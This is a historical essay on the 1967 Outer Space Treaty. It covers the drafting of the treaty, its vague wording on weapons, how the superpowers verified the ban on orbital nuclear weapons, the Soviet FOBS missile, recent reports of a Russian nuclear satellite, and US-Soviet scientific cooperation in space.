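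Article VI's duty to authorise and supervise private space companies fell almost entirely on the United States, because the Soviet Union had no such companies. But federal agencies already authorised and regulated Comsat, so the United States accepted a duty it was carrying out anyway. The burden has grown with the industry. *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty*, an opinion article in The Space Review, argues that the duty makes governments reluctant to let companies take large risks. That may be true, but the same duty had made private operators acceptable to the Soviet Union, which wanted none in space.

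### "The province of all mankind"

Article I makes space free for every country to explore and use, without discrimination. It adds that exploration and use should benefit all countries, whatever their level of development, and "shall be the province of all mankind". The American and Soviet drafters had referred to the common benefit partly to head off more demanding proposals from poorer countries. Brazil and others then got the language on development moved from the preamble into the binding text of Article I.

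Article I of the treaty says that space shall be explored and used for the benefit of all countries. Senators J. William Fulbright and Albert Gore asked whether this would require the United States to share its communications satellites, including military ones. Arthur Goldberg, the chief US negotiator, replied that the article stated general goals and that sharing any particular satellite would take a separate agreement. The Foreign Relations Committee recorded its understanding that the United States kept the right to decide how it shared the results of its space programme. Poorer countries gained an equal legal right to enter space, but the treaty left out an Egyptian-backed proposal that space powers should provide them with facilities.

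Article II forbids any country from appropriating the Moon or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. The article took only a few minutes of debate. In 1966 neither government could be sure of landing people on the Moon first, so a ban on claims protected whichever of them lost. The ban also reinforced free access, since a country that cannot own territory has no right to keep others out of it.

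The treaty's broad language also let each government present it as its own. In his *Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement* (1966), issued in December, Johnson dated progress on the treaty from 7 May, the day of his own proposal. Moscow could point out that the treaty had the scope it had asked for and that the first three articles came almost entirely from its draft. At the ceremony marking the treaty's entry into force in October 1967, Johnson praised Sputnik in front of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

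### What the drafters did not define

"Peaceful" could mean non-military or only non-aggressive. The difference mattered because both countries already had military satellites, and the United States was planning a military space station, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, while saying it supported using space "for peaceful purposes only". The drafters avoided the problem by applying the phrase to the Moon and other celestial bodies but not to the space between them. Article IV forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon, but in orbit it forbids only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

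India called the omission of conventional weapons "disastrous", and several other delegations questioned why the peaceful-use rule applied only to celestial bodies. The Soviet delegate replied that such questions could wait until after the treaty. Dembling and Arons argued that military activity in orbit must still be non-aggressive, because Article III applies the UN Charter to space. Their reading would restrain attacks but would not stop a country from deploying a conventional weapon in orbit.

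The drafters also left "weapons of mass destruction" undefined. This creates limited uncertainty, because Article IV names nuclear weapons separately, and a UN commission had listed radioactive, chemical and biological weapons under the phrase in 1948. The uncertainty is about newer weapons with comparable effects. The meaning of "orbit" became a problem sooner, because the Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) came down before completing a circuit of the Earth.

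Critics saw these gaps as flaws from the start. The biologist Joshua Lederberg predicted in the *Washington Post* that the Soviet Union and developing countries would use the opaque wording as a "propaganda club" against American space activities. The historian Walter McDougall later judged the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of making space a sanctuary. The Space Review argues instead that the vagueness was deliberate and kept powerful states in the treaty, since they would not have accepted precise limits on technologies they might need.

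The negotiating record supports this defence of vague wording for military satellites. A strict definition of "peaceful" would have outlawed reconnaissance, and neither government would have signed. The dispute over tracking stations also supports it, because an exact obligation nearly prevented agreement and a much weaker duty to "consider" requests allowed the treaty to go ahead. But the defence overstates the drafters' foresight. Many of them were in a hurry, and one delegate wanted "maximum results in a minimum time". Some rules also did not need to be vague. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is fairly clear, and both governments accepted it because neither planned to put them there. The treaty is vague or silent on activities for which both already had military programmes.

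The Outer Space Treaty did not settle whether a company that digs up lunar rock may own it. Article I permits the "use" of space, and in 1966 the French delegate named mining the Moon as a possible use, but Article II forbids appropriation. The 1979 Moon Agreement tried to answer the question internationally but won little support. In 2015 the United States decided that its companies could own what they dig up.

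### What the later agreements cost

Governments gave up almost nothing by promising to help astronauts in the 1968 Rescue Agreement, but they disagreed over whether to return spy satellites that came down in their territory. According to the CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, American officials framed their early proposals to avoid affecting reconnaissance satellites, while the Soviet bloc and some other countries wanted to exempt such satellites from any duty of return. When talks stalled, Goldberg recommended in a secret telegram that the agreement cover astronauts and leave out hardware. The final text covers both, but a country has to return an object only if the launching state asks for it and, when requested, identifies it. A government could therefore keep a satellite secret by not asking for it back.

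Under the Liability Convention of 1972, countries could owe substantial damages, and those that launched most bore most of the risk. During the 1966 talks, India had wanted launching states to be liable without proof of fault, and Australia had warned that such a rule would need limits. The convention adopted this rule but exempted damage in space. In January 1978 Kosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million.

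The Registration Convention of 1975 asked governments for information, which both superpowers guarded closely, but the general descriptions it requires are due only after launch. In 1966 Japan had wanted countries to notify the UN before any potentially harmful experiment in space, but the Soviet Union refused to give the Secretary-General that role. During the talks on rescue, Japan also pressed for announcements before launches. The 1975 convention does not require them, so the United States and the Soviet Union could join without giving advance notice of their spy satellites.

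## How did each side check on the other, and has the ban held?

The Outer Space Treaty gave no government the right to look inside another's satellite, so each had to rely on its own radars, cameras and intelligence services. In the 1960s the United States could count Soviet satellites but could not tell whether one carried a bomb. As of 30 November 2026, no country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. But a week earlier, German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch one before the end of the year.

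### What American sensors could see

In February 1967, while the Senate was preparing to vote on the treaty, Pentagon officials described how well the United States could detect weapons in orbit. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, which draws on declassified files, reports that they were very confident of detecting any satellite at launch and found low satellites easy to track. High satellites were harder to track, but a bomb dropped from a high orbit would take longer to come down, leaving more time to react. The officials conceded that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify.

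American trackers could measure Soviet test flights in detail, but the measurements did not always reveal what the flights were for. According to Time's *The Space Bomb*, by November 1967 the Americans had followed eleven launches, beginning in September 1966, in which the Soviet Union tried to bring a payload down within one orbit of the Earth. The White House file that holds *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967) also contains a memorandum on these flights, written that October. Its author knew that the vehicles flew between about 135 and 213 kilometres up, had an orbital period of 87.8 minutes, landed at a test site in southern Russia, and sent radio signals resembling those of warhead tests. He still concluded that the Soviet Union was most likely practising how to bring a spacecraft home from the Moon, when it was in fact testing a weapon.

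The test ban was easier to monitor than the 1963 resolution on orbital bombs, because a nuclear explosion in space gives off X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons that a distant sensor can register. The Vela satellites, which flew in pairs about 100,000 kilometres up, carried detectors for this radiation, and later models could also detect explosions in the atmosphere. The Space Review attributes the monitoring effort to the law, because the test ban was binding while the resolution was not, so Washington had no obligation to check that other countries kept to the resolution. The difficulty of detection probably mattered at least as much, since no instrument of the time could detect an unexploded bomb from a similar distance.

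The Pentagon did prepare ways to deal with a suspicious satellite, but Porteous describes how limited they were. Program 505's Nike Zeus missiles could reach only satellites below about 370 kilometres and needed five hours to respond. Program 437's Thor rockets needed 36 hours of tracking data before launch. Both systems carried nuclear warheads, so using either would have risked damage like that caused by Starfish Prime. The Air Force also had a version of Program 437 for photographing satellites, but it could do little and was short-lived.

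Program 922 came closest to real inspection. Its non-nuclear interceptor would have flown up to a satellite to examine it, and planners considered adding a detector for nuclear material. The programme lost its funding to the Vietnam War before its first test flight. When officials asked whether astronauts could inspect satellites instead, NASA warned, among other things, that the owner might have booby-trapped them.

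Officials also prepared a legal argument for inspecting Soviet satellites. They reasoned that a visual check from nearby would not count as harmful interference with another country's peaceful activities, and that a bomb was not a peaceful activity anyway. If strong evidence pointed to a weapon, they thought the right of self-defence would apply. Yet American negotiators in 1966 had orders to walk out if other countries insisted on access to satellites. The United States wanted to be able to approach Soviet satellites without giving anyone a right to board its own.

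The Soviet Union had radars and, from 1962, its own camera satellites. It could also read American newspapers. In June 1967, for example, the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was considering a missile defence with nuclear weapons in orbit. Americans had no comparable source on Soviet plans.

### One hidden bomb or forty

In a paper of 28 December 1966, Johnson administration officials explained why they could accept a ban they could only partly check. A single weapon in orbit, they wrote, "would not upset" the strategic balance. A useful system would need many bombs and much supporting activity, which would be extremely hard to hide. The United States needed only to learn of such a programme early enough to act, and they judged that it would. A memorandum to McNamara in February 1967 repeated the argument that a country could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit without detection,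 but not a large number.

This is the military-significance test, which Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, had applied to orbital bombs in 1963. Checks on the ban are good enough if the smallest number of bombs that would matter is greater than the largest number that a government could keep hidden. The officials did not need to know exactly how many bombs could be hidden. They could set an upper limit by counting the Soviet satellites whose purpose they had not established and assuming that each one was a bomb.

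McNamara supplied a rough value for *m* at a news conference in November 1967, when a reporter asked about a bomb that stayed in orbit. "One is of no value to them," he answered. The United States had about 40 bomber bases, and an attacker would need a substantial number of warheads to destroy them. Forty is therefore close to a minimum, even if every bomb works and hits its target. An attacker could time 40 satellites to arrive together at a moment he chose, but he would need several times as many to maintain a constant threat. Even 40 satellites without an obvious purpose would have been hard to miss among the launches of the 1960s.

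In September 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty but noted that the United States could not verify whether a satellite carried banned weapons, and said they were "seriously concerned" about this. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, told the Senate the following March that the country had to learn to detect such weapons and deal with them, "with or without a treaty". *The Orbital Bombing System*, which calls for a wider missile defence than McNamara wanted, cites that testimony against him.

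The Space Review suggests that the Chiefs also saw the treaty as an argument for funding projects such as the Air Force's planned crewed space station. Even if so, they were right on the facts, and the administration's own experts agreed with them about the sensors. The two sides disagreed about how much damage a single undetected bomb could do. The administration's answer was sound for an attack on bomber bases, but its paper did not cover a bomb meant to destroy other satellites, although Starfish Prime had shown four years earlier that one explosion could disable satellites.

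### How spy satellites became acceptable

All of this monitoring required each government to tolerate the other's satellites, and at first the Soviet Union did not. In June 1962, in the draft declaration that would also have kept private companies out of space, it called gathering intelligence by satellite incompatible with mankind's aims in space. That spring it had flown its first successful camera satellite. As its own pictures became more useful, it had less reason to object, and by the autumn of 1963 Soviet diplomats had stopped pressing the issue. In 1964 Khrushchev told William Benton, a visiting former American senator, that Soviet satellites photographed American bases, and offered to show him the pictures.

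Neither government said much about its satellites in public. To protect reconnaissance, Kennedy had created a committee on space talks. In 1972 it was still studying how much the United States should disclose, according to a list of its work released by the NRO, which ran the U.S. satellites.

The agreements that Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972 turned this tolerance into law. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Counting launchers from above was the only way to check such limits without inspectors. Each agreement therefore contains the same three undertakings:

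- Each side will check compliance with its own national technical means, in a manner consistent with international law.
- Neither side will interfere with the other's national technical means when they are used for this purpose.
- Neither side will deliberately conceal things in order to impede verification, although neither has to change its normal construction practices.

Neither text mentions satellites, which suited both governments because they did not want to describe them. No American president openly acknowledged photographic reconnaissance from space until 1978. The ABM Treaty also set up a standing commission where each side could privately raise doubts about the other's conduct, but the Outer Space Treaty has no such body for suspected weapons in orbit.

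The promise protected only satellites that were checking those agreements, and it did not stop either country from building weapons that could attack satellites. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026), a study of Russian thinking about war in low Earth orbit (LEO), describes a Soviet interceptor satellite that would approach its target and explode beside it. Work on it began in 1961, and it was in service from 1978 to 1993. Still, neither government is known to have destroyed one of the other's satellites. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces, which repeated the promise not to interfere, expired in February 2026.

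### The missile that stopped short of an orbit

On 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the Outer Space Treaty entered into force, McNamara told reporters that the Soviet Union was probably developing a partial-orbit missile called FOBS. An ordinary ICBM climbs to about 1,300 kilometres, high enough for American early-warning radars to detect it from far away. A FOBS warhead would stay at about 160 kilometres and could approach from the south, which those radars did not cover. About 800 kilometres and three minutes from the target, a rocket would slow the warhead so that it fell, and until then nobody could calculate where it would land.

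McNamara thought FOBS was meant to catch American bombers on the ground by denying them the warning they needed to take off. Stein describes it as a way round Safeguard, an American missile defence, but the United States adopted Safeguard only in 1969, after the tests. McNamara's explanation fits the dates better, though Soviet planners may well have had earlier American missile-defence projects in mind. The United States was already deploying over-the-horizon radars, which could detect a FOBS launch and give about 15 minutes' warning.

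A reporter asked whether the weapon broke the treaty. McNamara said it did not, because the Soviet Union had agreed "not to place warheads in full orbit". A week later the State Department sent American embassies a fuller defence:

- There was no sign that the test vehicles carried nuclear weapons, and Article IV applies only to objects that carry them.
- The treaty does not stop a country from developing or testing a system that could carry them.
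- FOBS was based on land and came down before completing a circuit, so it worked essentially as an ICBM did.

Later accounts, including The Space Review, credit McNamara with all three arguments, but in the transcript he used only the one about full orbits, which was the weakest. Edward Welsh, executive secretary of the White House's space council, wrote the next day that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way around. Bringing it down early does not change that. Welsh was right about the physics, so a FOBS with a live warhead would have briefly put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

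Spurgeon Keeny, who worked on arms control for the National Security Council, agreed with Welsh that the missing warhead was the real reason the tests were legal. But he thought the treaty was meant to stop countries from keeping weapons overhead in peacetime as a threat, and that FOBS belonged with ICBMs. The text gives him some support, because it forbids countries to place nuclear weapons in orbit or to "station such weapons in outer space in any other manner". The word "other" implies that placing something in orbit is a way of stationing it. Keeny worried more about what McNamara had implied. The Soviet vehicle could clearly make several circuits, and if it did so in a future test, Americans would expect their government to call it a violation, even with no evidence of a warhead aboard. He advised colleagues to play down the distinction.

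*Soviet Orbital Bomb*, a newspaper report from that November, described key members of Congress who privately rejected McNamara's calm view. State Department officials had received no advance notice of his announcement, and some argued internally that the treaty did not mention full orbits. A West German foreign ministry official told American diplomats that FOBS was a bad sign of Soviet intentions on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and asked why Washington had volunteered that it was legal.

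That other treaty may explain the answer. The two superpowers were then trying to finish an agreement to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, which they signed in July 1968. The Space Review concludes that the ruling owed more to the need for Soviet help with that agreement than to a close reading of Article IV. This is a plausible inference, but the White House papers on FOBS give other reasons. An accusation that Washington could not prove would damage the Outer Space Treaty, and McNamara wanted talks with Moscow on limiting strategic weapons.

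The United States also gained legally. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* points out that the new American missile defence, Sentinel, was to use nuclear-armed interceptors that exploded about 560 kilometres up, which a broad reading of the ban would have called into question. The State Department also told embassies that the treaty would not prevent the United States from building a FOBS. The same essay describes Program 437 as a countermeasure to FOBS, but Program 437 needed 36 hours of tracking and could hardly have stopped a warhead that came down within 90 minutes.

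*Space and Verification*, a policy paper on checking space agreements, warns that verification becomes mere monitoring if governments detect a violation but do not accuse the violator. The warning does not quite fit 1967, because tests without warheads broke no rule. It better fits the further claim in the State Department's message that even a live warhead on a test would be acceptable if it came down early. By saying this in advance, the Americans conceded more than the case required.

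The Soviet Union built 18 FOBS silos near its main test range. Sources date the start of service to 1968 or 1969; Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* gives 25 August 1969 for the first operational unit. No FOBS ever carried a nuclear warhead into orbit. The SALT II treaty of 1979 explicitly banned fractional orbital missiles, but the United States never ratified it. The Soviet Union dismantled its FOBS in 1983.

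The idea has since come back. China has tested an orbital weapon, and in May 2026 Russia tested its Sarmat missile, which can reach the United States by the southern route. When Vladimir Putin presented Sarmat in 2018, the State Department accused Russia of breaking a different treaty and did not mention Article IV, which would have been hard to invoke after the 1967 ruling.

### Russia's nuclear satellite

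In February 2024 the chairman of the House intelligence committee asked President Biden to declassify information about a Russian threat, as PISM's *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities* (2024) recounts. American officials then said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Putin denied it. In April the United States and Japan proposed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban in Article IV. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, arguing that the text should have covered all types of weapons in space.

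Much of the dispute concerns Kosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022. Moscow says it tests equipment against radiation. According to SWP (2025), published by a Berlin research institute, American officials doubt this because the radiation in its orbit, though high, is too weak for such tests. The institute also reports a consensus that Kosmos 2553 is not itself a live weapon. By April 2025 the satellite appeared to be spinning out of control, according to commercial radar and telescope data reported by the Taipei Times (2025), but outside observers still have to guess its purpose.

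On 23 November 2026 two German broadcasters and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Russia might launch an armed successor, Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. They said it had stood fully built near Moscow for several years and could be in space within 60 days. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, traces the story to intelligence warnings from early November that some NATO states had shared. He notes that the articles variously say that Russia "could" launch, that intelligence services assume it intends to, and that it "apparently plans" to, so readers cannot tell how confident the analysts were.

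According to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026), German officials neither confirmed nor denied the reports. The Russian embassy in Berlin called them propaganda and said that Russia strictly observes the 1967 treaty. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole (2026) for *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* that he saw no evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit. The public case therefore rests on intelligence that nobody outside the intelligence services can examine. But the American assessment that a weapon is in development has been public since 2024, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) treats Sputnik-S as the probable operational version of Kosmos 2553.

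Stein explains why Russia might want such a weapon now. Conventional interceptors suited the Cold War, when the United States had only a few valuable satellites. They would work poorly against commercial networks such as Starlink, whose thousands of cheap satellites have helped Ukraine, or against the space-based interceptors planned for the American Golden Dome missile defence. A nuclear explosion could disable many satellites at once. According to a Pentagon study that Porteous cites, one low-yield explosion could disable every unprotected satellite in low orbit within weeks or months.

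Officials in 1966 could tolerate a disguised warhead because *m* was at least 40 for an attack on bomber bases, so one warhead hardly mattered. For an attack on satellites *m* is one, and a government can still hide one bomb, so officials today cannot tolerate it. Counting satellites no longer works as a check either, because around 15,800 working satellites now orbit the Earth.

Basing the bomb in orbit may still add less than it seems. In 1962 both countries set off nuclear weapons in space with rockets launched from the ground, and Russia could do so again today. The test ban forbids the explosion, but no treaty stops a country from keeping a suitable missile ready. Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), a report on a meeting in Geneva, argues that a bomb already in orbit would shorten the warning and might tempt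 its owner to use it early in a crisis for fear of losing it. Those differences are real, but they are about timing. To gain them, Russia would give up a 59-year-old rule, and the explosion would harm its own satellites too.

The same report considers how governments could check compliance with the ban now. Inspectors could visit launch sites, or satellites could fly close to a suspect spacecraft and measure its neutrons and gamma rays. The experts expect no single method to be enough. Porteous is more optimistic and writes that modern sensors can detect nuclear material from significant distances. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so a detector one kilometre away receives a ten-thousandth of what it would at ten metres. An inspecting satellite would probably have to come very close, and a wary government could treat that as an attack. Inspection before launch avoids this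 problem but needs Russia's consent. Cotterell (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, suggests raising the options in the talks on nuclear risk that the United States, Russia and China recently agreed to hold.

### Whom did the ban restrain?

For most of its history, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit required little of governments. The United States had announced in 1962 that it had no programme to put such weapons in orbit, and its bombardment satellites never got past the design stage. UNIDIR's *The long shadow of the nuclear age on space security governance* (2025) says the early treaties recognised that a nuclear competition in orbit was dangerous and offered no meaningful military advantage. Compliance therefore doesn't show that the ban would restrain a government that saw an advantage in breaking it.

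The best evidence of real restraint comes from an orbital missile defence that the *New York Times* reported in June 1967. The Joint Chiefs had tried in 1963 to keep that option open. The State Department's legal adviser, Leonard Meeker, now advised the Pentagon that it would violate the treaty, since it would station nuclear weapons in orbit permanently and nobody could tell defensive ones from offensive ones. The United States built ground-based interceptors instead. The treaty ruled out something part of the American military wanted, though a workable substitute was available.

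The Soviet record is harder to interpret. The FOBS vehicle could have made several orbits, but in the tests the Americans tracked, the Soviet Union tried to bring it down within one. In the first two, the vehicle apparently exploded in orbit. The Soviet Union never put a live warhead into orbit. The treaty may have shaped those choices. But McNamara pointed out that extra orbits would only have given the Americans more warning and more time to shoot the weapon down, so Soviet planners would probably have done the same without a treaty.

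Conventional weapons offer a rough comparison, because the treaty does not prohibit them in orbit. The Soviet Union built its interceptor satellites, and the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists probable Russian prototypes launched in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025. Countries built orbital weapons that were legal and useful, but not the banned ones, which were of little use. The comparison therefore cannot show whether they held back because of the ban or because the weapons were of little use.

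Sputnik-S could distinguish between the two, because Russia now appears to have a military use for a weapon that Article IV forbids. If the German reports are right, Russia has kept one on the ground for several years while saying it still supports the treaty. The treaty may be part of the reason, but the satellite may not have been ready, or Moscow may have feared the reaction of China, which has many satellites of its own in low orbit.

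## What did the two countries' scientists achieve together?

The ban on bombs in orbit only required each government not to put them there. Scientific cooperation required both to share data, and the Soviet Union shared little in the 1960s. The 1962 agreement between NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences led to one communications test, a weather link that carried no Soviet satellite data for nearly two years, and a textbook that took a decade to appear. The most productive joint work began in 1975, when American experiments first flew on Soviet satellites carrying laboratory animals, and it continued after formal cooperation had lapsed.

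### A satellite for the Geophysical Year

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) ran from July 1957 to December 1958, to coincide with a period of intense solar activity. It grew out of a meeting of American scientists in Maryland in 1950, and the Soviet Union joined late. Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* recounts that the Soviet authorities let the May 1954 deadline for proposals pass. That October, Soviet delegates sat silent in Rome while the organisers adopted an American plan to launch satellites during the IGY.

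On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite. Four days later Leonid Sedov, a Soviet gas dynamics expert attending a congress in Copenhagen, told reporters that a Soviet satellite was possible within two years. Sedov chaired an Academy commission on spaceflight, but according to Siddiqi none of its members had any direct connection with the missile programme. Sergei Korolev, whose design bureau was building the R-7 missile, was the man who could launch a satellite.

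Korolev had been lobbying for a satellite for years with little success. Three days after Sedov's press conference, Korolev and two senior officials asked Khrushchev for permission to launch one during the IGY (*Note of M. V. Khrunichev, V. M. Riabikov, and S. P. Korolev*, 1955). At a meeting on 30 August, an artillery officer objected that satellites should wait until the missile had finished its tests, but the chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission apparently overruled him. Siddiqi thinks the satellite's possible military uses and the chance to showcase Soviet science during the IGY probably helped Korolev. The IGY had also given Korolev an American rival and a deadline, and that same day he told scientists at the Academy that he hoped to launch before it began.

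The IGY also required its members to share data freely. Cross counts the Soviet Union among the chief contributors in nearly every field, and the Soviet Union supplied 15 of the 48 ships for oceanography. But the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, called Soviet compliance in space science poor in its *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985). The Soviet Union gave almost no useful advance information about its satellites and released only limited, already processed findings. The same government was under the same data rules for the same 18 months in both cases, so the most likely reason for the difference is that the satellites were launched on a missile.

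### A regular place to meet

In 1958 the International Council of Scientific Unions, which had set up the IGY, founded the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR). Fellous and Tinjod (2018), in *COSPAR, a young 60-year old space research organisation*, describe it as an independent forum, outside the United Nations, for scientists from the two space powers. COSPAR dates its first symposium, in Nice, to January 1960. COSPAR had no authority over either country's space programme, but its meetings gave Soviet and American officials an ordinary reason to be in the same city. NASA's Hugh Dryden and the Soviet Academy's Anatoli Blagonravov later met during its sessions in Florence and Mar del Plata, Argentina.

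Scientists also discussed what the two countries might do together. Cross describes a four-day meeting in Vermont in 1961, where researchers from ten countries, including the Soviet Union, outlined shared weather and communications satellites, an exchange of data on space biology, and a common programme for exploring the Moon and planets. That January, Kennedy had publicly invited the Soviet Union to join similar projects, and a panel under Jerome Wiesner drew up detailed proposals, but Soviet officials showed no interest.

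The Soviet position changed after the Communist Party's congress in October 1961 called for closer cooperation with other countries in trade, culture and science. In December the Soviet delegation ended its boycott of the UN committee on outer space. *The Partnership*, a NASA history (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), treats these decisions as preparation for the overture that followed.

### From a congratulatory letter to an agreement

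On 20 February 1962 John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth. Khrushchev congratulated the Americans and suggested that the two countries pool their efforts in space (*Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). Kennedy welcomed the idea at once, which surprised NASA, and told reporters that the United States now had "more chips on the table".

His detailed proposals followed on 7 March. Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programmes, had favoured projects in which each country built and flew its own equipment and the two then exchanged data, so that neither had to show the other its hardware. Eugene Skolnikoff, a former White House science aide, later complained that NASA had chosen only what it found convenient and had avoided joint research and development. Frutkin replied that NASA should pursue what was possible.

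Khrushchev replied on 20 March. He accepted cooperation on weather and communications satellites and on mapping the Earth's magnetic field, and he added the rescue of spacecraft and space law. But he warned that the scale of cooperation would depend partly on disarmament, because military and space rockets worked on the same principles. He said the two countries could not build spacecraft together until there was a disarmament agreement.

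Dryden and Blagonravov first met in New York a week later. Blagonravov had helped plan the scientific programme for the first Soviet satellites, but Dryden concluded that he had few instructions from Moscow and had not discussed the proposals in detail with his colleagues. When Blagonravov raised American nuclear tests and spy satellites, Dryden replied that he had authority only over technical matters, and *The Partnership* records that Blagonravov dropped the subject. Dryden was also unsure of his own government's intentions. In May he asked a State Department official whether Kennedy wanted real cooperation or a public display, and the official assured him that Kennedy wanted real cooperation.

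They agreed in Geneva on 8 June that the two countries would exchange weather data and eventually coordinate their weather satellites. Each would launch a satellite to map Earth's magnetic field. They would also test long-distance communication by bouncing radio signals off Echo 2, an American balloon satellite 41 metres across.

Neither negotiator could commit his government. The agreement allowed two months for changes, and according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and the Air Force took part in the American review before Kennedy approved it in July. The heads of NASA and the Academy confirmed the agreement by letter in October, but the Cuban missile crisis delayed the announcement until 5 December. The Geneva talks ended four months before the crisis began, so they don't support Cross's claim that space diplomacy went on despite it. The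 evidence shows only that the crisis delayed an existing agreement without destroying it.

### What arrived, and when

NASA launched Echo 2 on 25 January 1964. Soviet observatories photographed the balloon as it inflated and sent their pictures and tracking data to NASA. They did not send radar data, which the Americans wanted most, but they had never promised to. In February and March, the Jodrell Bank radio telescope in England and an observatory near the Soviet city of Gorky held 34 communication exercises. The Soviet side received signals but would not transmit any. Dryden told the Senate that the technical benefits were modest and that the test had mainly been good practice in organising something together.

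The weather link, a cable between Moscow and Suitland, Maryland, opened in October 1964. People called it the "cold line" to distinguish it from the emergency hot line. The first Soviet satellite data came from Kosmos 122 in August 1966, a surprise that cheered American weather officials, according to *Weather Data* (The Press, 1966). According to OTA, the Soviet data arrived late and were of poorer quality than the Americans had expected. OTA blamed both weak Soviet data-processing equipment and unwillingness, which are hard for the recipient to tell apart.

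In September 1966 the North American air defence command, NORAD (1966), reported that Soviet users were picking up signals from American weather satellites but refusing to admit it.

The magnetic project produced even less. The two countries exchanged readings from ground observatories but none from satellites. In 1964 Dryden and Blagonravov also agreed to publish a joint work on space biology and medicine, but it did not come out until 1975 and 1976, largely because Soviet replies took up to two years.

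By March 1965 Dryden was describing the whole arrangement as "a form of limited coordination of programs and exchange of information". *The Partnership* quotes him as saying that the Soviet side had not responded to any proposal that would have let Americans see its hardware.

NASA's negotiators remembered this when talks resumed in Moscow in January 1971. Soviet officials wanted a general agreement, but the Americans insisted on goals as specific as possible. The resulting agreement provided for an exchange of lunar samples from the American Apollo and Soviet Luna missions, and for five joint working groups, including one on space biology and medicine.

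### Rats, monkeys and a lapsed agreement

Bion was a series of Soviet satellites that carried animals and plants into orbit and brought them back. The Soviet Union ran the first two flights alone and then invited foreign scientists. The first American experiments flew on Kosmos 782, which launched in November 1975 and spent 19.5 days in orbit.

The next flight with American experiments was Kosmos 936, in August 1977. According to NASA's *The US/USSR Biological Satellite Program*, it carried 30 young male rats. Twenty were weightless throughout the flight, while a centrifuge spun the other ten to reproduce Earth's gravity. All 30 went through the same launch, confinement and landing, so if only the weightless rats lost bone or muscle, the researchers could attribute the loss to weightlessness rather than the stress of the journey.

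The programme gave American scientists access to biological satellites during the roughly ten years before animals began to fly on the Space Shuttle, when the United States had none of its own. The Soviet Union gained American experiments and instruments for flights it was already making. Grindeland, Ilyin and colleagues (2005) report in *International collaboration on Russian spacecraft and the case for free flyer biosatellites* that nine of the 11 flights over 22 years were international. The scientists began by sharing tissue from dead rats and progressed to jointly planned experiments that measured monkeys' bodies during flight.

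They also write, correctly, that the flights continued regardless of political differences. In 1982 the United States let the intergovernmental space agreement of 1972 expire, as part of its sanctions over martial law in Poland. A year later Kosmos 1514 carried monkeys and four American medical devices. OTA explains that the two sides had planned this work before the agreement lapsed and that their governments let it go ahead under arrangements between NASA and the Academy. Diplomats had already approved the work, which cost little and revealed nothing about missiles.

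Other scientists found ways around the lapse. Two Soviet probes sent to Venus and Halley's Comet carried three American-designed instruments, although NASA had no agreement with the Soviet side. A dust counter from the University of Chicago travelled as part of a West German package, and the other two went through Hungary. The Soviet Union did not officially recognise the American role. By 1984, Soviet officials were saying that exchanges between individual scientists could not continue without a new agreement between the governments.

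### Did the scientists cause any of it?

The argument that a shared scientific community helps cause cooperation has three parts. Researchers who accept the same evidence can settle facts before their governments settle policy, those who have worked together have some idea of whom they can trust, and leaders who decide to cooperate find people ready to do it. Cross adds that enthusiasts had thought of spaceflight since the 1920s as a peaceful undertaking for all of humanity, and she argues that their conviction explains why rivals chose to cooperate in space and not in some easier field.

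She is right that the race story leaves out a great deal. Around 55 countries took part in NASA's cooperative programmes during the 1960s, but that figure mostly reflects American work with countries other than the Soviet Union. Much of her evidence on the two superpowers consists of letters, proposals and speeches, including Kennedy's 1963 offer of a joint Moon landing, and she concedes that the effort to cooperate was often stronger than the cooperation itself. She denies that the Soviet side stalled, citing a Soviet statement of April 1962 that the country published all its space research in detail. American experience during the IGY and after 1962 contradicts that statement.

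Timing is a bigger problem for her argument. The ideal of peaceful spaceflight persisted throughout, so it cannot explain why cooperation came and went. Politics explains this much better. Soviet interest followed the party congress of 1961, faded under new leaders and during the Vietnam War, and revived with détente. After 1978 it was mainly the United States that cut back cooperation, first over human rights and then over Afghanistan and Poland.

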